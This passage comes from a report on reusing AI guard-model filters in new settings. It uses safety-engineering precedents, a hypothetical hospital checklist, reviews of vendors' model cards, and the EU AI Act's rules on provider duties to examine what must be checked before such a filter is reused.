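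The old and new environments must be similar. People must be able to observe every failure and must record each one, along with the operating time. A bug fix usually makes the component a different one, so its record starts again.

The necessary operating time depends on the claim. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems, and Schäbe and Braband put the minimum for the lowest level at 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, such a record limits the failure rate to about

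3 / 300,000 = 1 in 100,000 hours

The Therac-25 had run for an estimated 50,000 hours by the day before its first overdose, a sixth of the minimum. Ariane 4's component had run for perhaps 116 hours over 116 missions, which would have been far too few even if the trajectory had not changed.

A popular AI filter is used so much that its vendor can easily cite a long track record. Suppose a filter checked a billion messages last year and customers reported hardly any misses. The logs prove that it checked a billion messages, but nobody recorded the harmful ones that passed unnoticed. The track record is therefore good evidence that the filter stays online but very weak evidence about its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches. Attackers make the track record even less reliable as a guide because they choose inputs that the filter mishandles.

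### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, also describes a way to reuse a component without relying on its track record. A supplier often develops a chip or software before it knows which car will contain it. The standard calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a use, derives safety requirements from it, and builds and tests the component against them. It then hands over the assumptions with the product.

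The carmaker then has to confirm each assumption for the actual car. A chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip within a tenth of a second if it freezes. If the car has no such circuit, the carmaker can add one, ask for a different chip, or show that the difference does not matter. This goes further than the Ariane board's declaration of limitation because the carmaker has to respond to every assumption.

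Without such a procedure, assumptions tend to disappear. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, argues that programmers manage complexity by hiding details, and hide or discard vital assumptions in the process. He proposes that software check its own assumptions when someone installs or runs it. In one of his examples, newer memory chips can fail in ways that older ones did not. Programmers would write a version of the memory-handling code for each way a chip might fail, and an installation tool would identify the chip and pick the matching version.

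Some code around guard models already does a little of this. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes software that connects one of NVIDIA's guard models to other programs. The software accepts one prompt, with or without one reply, and raises an error if a developer passes it a list, which exposes a mistake that might otherwise have been silent. If the guard model returns no readable verdict, the software treats the text as unsafe.

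### A chat filter goes to hospital

Suppose a company built a filter for a public chatbot, and a hospital wants to use it in an assistant for patients and nurses. The assistant searches the hospital's guidelines and can cancel appointments. The left-hand column is the filter's checklist of assumptions. (The filter and the hospital are invented.)

| The filter's maker assumed that | In the hospital | Confirmed? |
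|---|---|---|
| About 1% of messages are harmful | Nobody has measured the share | Unknown |
| A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm | Either mistake could cost a life | No |
| Messages are in English | Many patients write in Spanish | No |
| Messages have at most 300 words | Patients paste in letters of 2,000 words | No |
| Questions about lethal doses break the rules | Nurses need to ask about toxic doses | No |
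| The filter reads only the user's message | It reads the whole prompt, including guidelines | No |
| The model can only write text | The assistant can cancel appointments | No |
| The filter protects version 3 of the model | The hospital uses version 3 | Yes, until the next update |
| Users are healthy adults | Some are in crisis and some are children | No |
| Attackers only want to provoke a rude answer | The assistant cannot open medical records, so there is little to steal | Yes, while this stays true |

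The hospital can still reuse the filter after a "no", but it has to respond to that answer. The sixth line is the easiest to deal with, since the hospital can run the filter before the search. The filter then doesn't check the guidelines, which is acceptable only if outsiders cannot edit them.

The line about costs needs more thought. If the filter blocks a patient who writes "I have taken twenty tablets", the false alarm may be as dangerous as a miss. The hospital could pass flagged messages to a nurse at once instead of blocking them. A false alarm would then take a few minutes of the nurse's time, so the cost rule would allow a much lower threshold.

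"How much paracetamol is fatal?" may be a routine question from a nurse and a warning sign from a patient. A filter that processes only the text must treat both the same way, so no threshold will work for questions about doses. The hospital needs a separate policy for staff, and the filter needs information about who is asking.

Performance on Spanish and on long letters needs to be tested locally, as described in the previous section. The unknown base rate needs to be estimated through a shadow deployment with some labelling. The checklist has turned a vague worry about reuse into these specific tasks, though it has not measured anything.

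### What the makers of guard models publish

Makers of guard models publish some of these assumptions in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. IBM's are fairly strict. Ollama's download page for IBM's guard model, *Granite Guardian 4.1*, lists English as the only supported language and describes uses that include checking documents in RAG systems and the work of agents. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) restricts the model to one prescribed format, in which it answers yes or no to a stated criterion.

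The language limit is easy to miss. IBM built the guard model on a general model, and *Granite 4.1 8B* (2026) lists twelve languages for that base model, including Spanish. The hospital could read the base model's card instead of the guard model's and conclude that the filter covers its patients.

The yes-or-no format also lets a poorly worded criterion reverse the safeguard. According to *GraniteGuardian*, another page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, "yes" means that a text meets the criterion, and the connecting software treats that as a violation. A developer who writes the criterion as "the text is safe for patients" would therefore block safe messages and pass dangerous ones. Patients would complain about the blocked messages, which could reveal the error.

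NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) has a broader stated use. The model judges prompts and replies for text-only models and models that accept text and a single image, and it can apply a customer's own policy. The model card's "Use Case" entry covers these formats but does not mention the age of the users, the harm a miss could cause or the skill of attackers. The entry for deployment geography is "Global", so a hospital can learn from it where it may use the model but not how well the model works in Spanish. In the documentation for a related guard model, NVIDIA entered "Not Applicable" in the field for the groups of people across whom it has tested for comparable results.

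Both companies describe a verdict in words, so there is no stated threshold to compare with the checklist's line about costs. The maker's training determined how readily the model answers "unsafe", and a customer has to infer the implied cost ratio from tests.

A published test result can also come from the wrong setting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes language tests run in a chat setting, although OpenAI does not intend its guard models for chat. A good score in Spanish conversation would be weak evidence that the model can apply a Spanish hospital's rules. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also says that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that its guard models may be too slow or costly to run on everything.

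OpenAI also gives away ready-made safety policies for products that teenagers use, but cautions that these don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

The model card for a small banking-chatbot filter hosted by FriendliAI is one of the more useful ones because it lists uses to avoid. The filter does not judge a model's replies, and its makers have not validated it outside financial services, so a hospital could quickly rule it out by reading the card. The makers also warn that its scores in different languages are not directly comparable, since only the English test includes general toxicity.

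### What the contracts leave to the customer

The makers' terms and documents leave most of the checking to the developer who builds the product. In the terms for its packaged version of the model, NVIDIA makes customers responsible for ensuring that their use complies with all applicable laws. NVIDIA also states in the documentation for a guard model that integration into an AI system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". It recommends testing both the parts and the whole system, but doesn't specify a number of examples or a minimum recall. For its own model, IBM advises testing custom criteria before production.

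This division of responsibility makes sense up to a point, because only the hospital knows its patients. But the hospital doesn't know which texts the filter was trained on or where it failed in the maker's tests. Contract terms also don't ensure that anyone does the checking, as shown when toy makers easily got access to models for adults.

### When a new purpose makes a new provider

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of this responsibility. It distinguishes a provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Most of the duties fall on providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk.

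Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a deployer becomes the provider of a system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital would take over the provider's duties if it used a general assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Those duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and having the system assessed for conformity with the Act.

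The original company would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the new provider. Amendments from July 2026 specify that this help includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, giving access for testing, and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". This resembles the arrangement for a safety element out of context, in which the maker discloses the element's limits and the party that knows the new setting checks them.

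The original company doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair, but a hospital that overlooks the exclusion would have all the duties of a provider and no right under that paragraph to learn how the system fails. Suppliers of parts, such as filters, must agree in writing what information they will share with the provider, but the Act exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Many guard models have open licences, so their makers may have no such duty to the hospital.

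None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (Annex I), such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

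It can also be hard to tell when a purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this is particularly hard with general-purpose and agentic systems. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

Even with perfect guidelines, Article 25 would not cover many of the failures described in earlier sections. A filter can lose most of its recall because customers start writing in another language or a supplier updates the model, while the system's purpose stays the same.

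### Duties for modified models and for image generators

The Commission's guidance of July 2025 covers companies that modify a general-purpose model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only in certain cases. As a rough test, the guidance suggests asking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Yet fine-tuning ruined some of the probes in Duan's experiments, so a company can disable a safeguard while staying far below the legal threshold.

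A newer law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.

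The law's explanatory recitals list refusal training, safe prompt design and filters among the possible safeguards. These should be reasonable for the specific system and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images "in each specific case". A company that copies a filter from a text chatbot to an image generator could hardly meet that standard by citing the filter's record on text. Recitals guide how a law is read but don't create duties on their own, and this ban covers only two kinds of harm. For those harms, though, the provider has to consider whether the safeguard works in its new setting.

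### Do checklists help?

People can complete a checklist without checking a safeguard's limits. Featherless' *mistral-nemotron-safety-guard* describes a guard model whose automatically generated card marks many details about its training and intended use as "More Information Needed". A buyer could still tick the box for "has a model card". The Therac-25 also had a safety analysis, but it left out programming errors.

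The risk is smaller if every line states something a test could prove wrong. "Recall of at least 85% on 400 Spanish messages from patients" meets that standard, while "suitable for healthcare" is too vague to test. Software can also enforce some limits, for example by raising an error when a message is too long. A manager under pressure can still write "yes" without running the test, but a signed entry at least shows who confirmed what.

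Makers also can't foresee every use. De Florio quotes the computer scientist James Horning, who thought the most overlooked risk in software engineering was that "the environment will do something the designer never anticipated". A safety element out of context partly avoids this problem, because the supplier describes the one setting it had in mind and leaves the integrator to compare that with the new one. For example, NVIDIA can state that its model reads one image at a time without having thought about hospitals.

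But makers can only write down the assumptions they know about, and nobody at AECL knew that the software relied on the Therac-20's circuits. To find hidden dependencies like that, the hospital still has to make the filter fail on purpose and see what stops the harm.

The objection about small deployers is harder to answer. Labelling 400 messages at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours, and finding enough harmful ones takes longer. In the amending law, EU legislators acknowledge that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. The law lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management, and gives them priority in the test environments that the EU's AI Office sets up. These measures reduce paperwork more than testing, and member states have until August 2027 to have their own test environments running. Makers could help more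 by supplying each filter with labelled test messages that many customers could share.

A small clinic can also change the setting to suit the filter. If it offered the assistant only to its staff, in English, with a 300-word limit and no power to cancel appointments, four of the seven lines marked "no" would become "yes". It would still have to move the filter ahead of the search, rewrite the rule about doses and decide how serious a miss would be.
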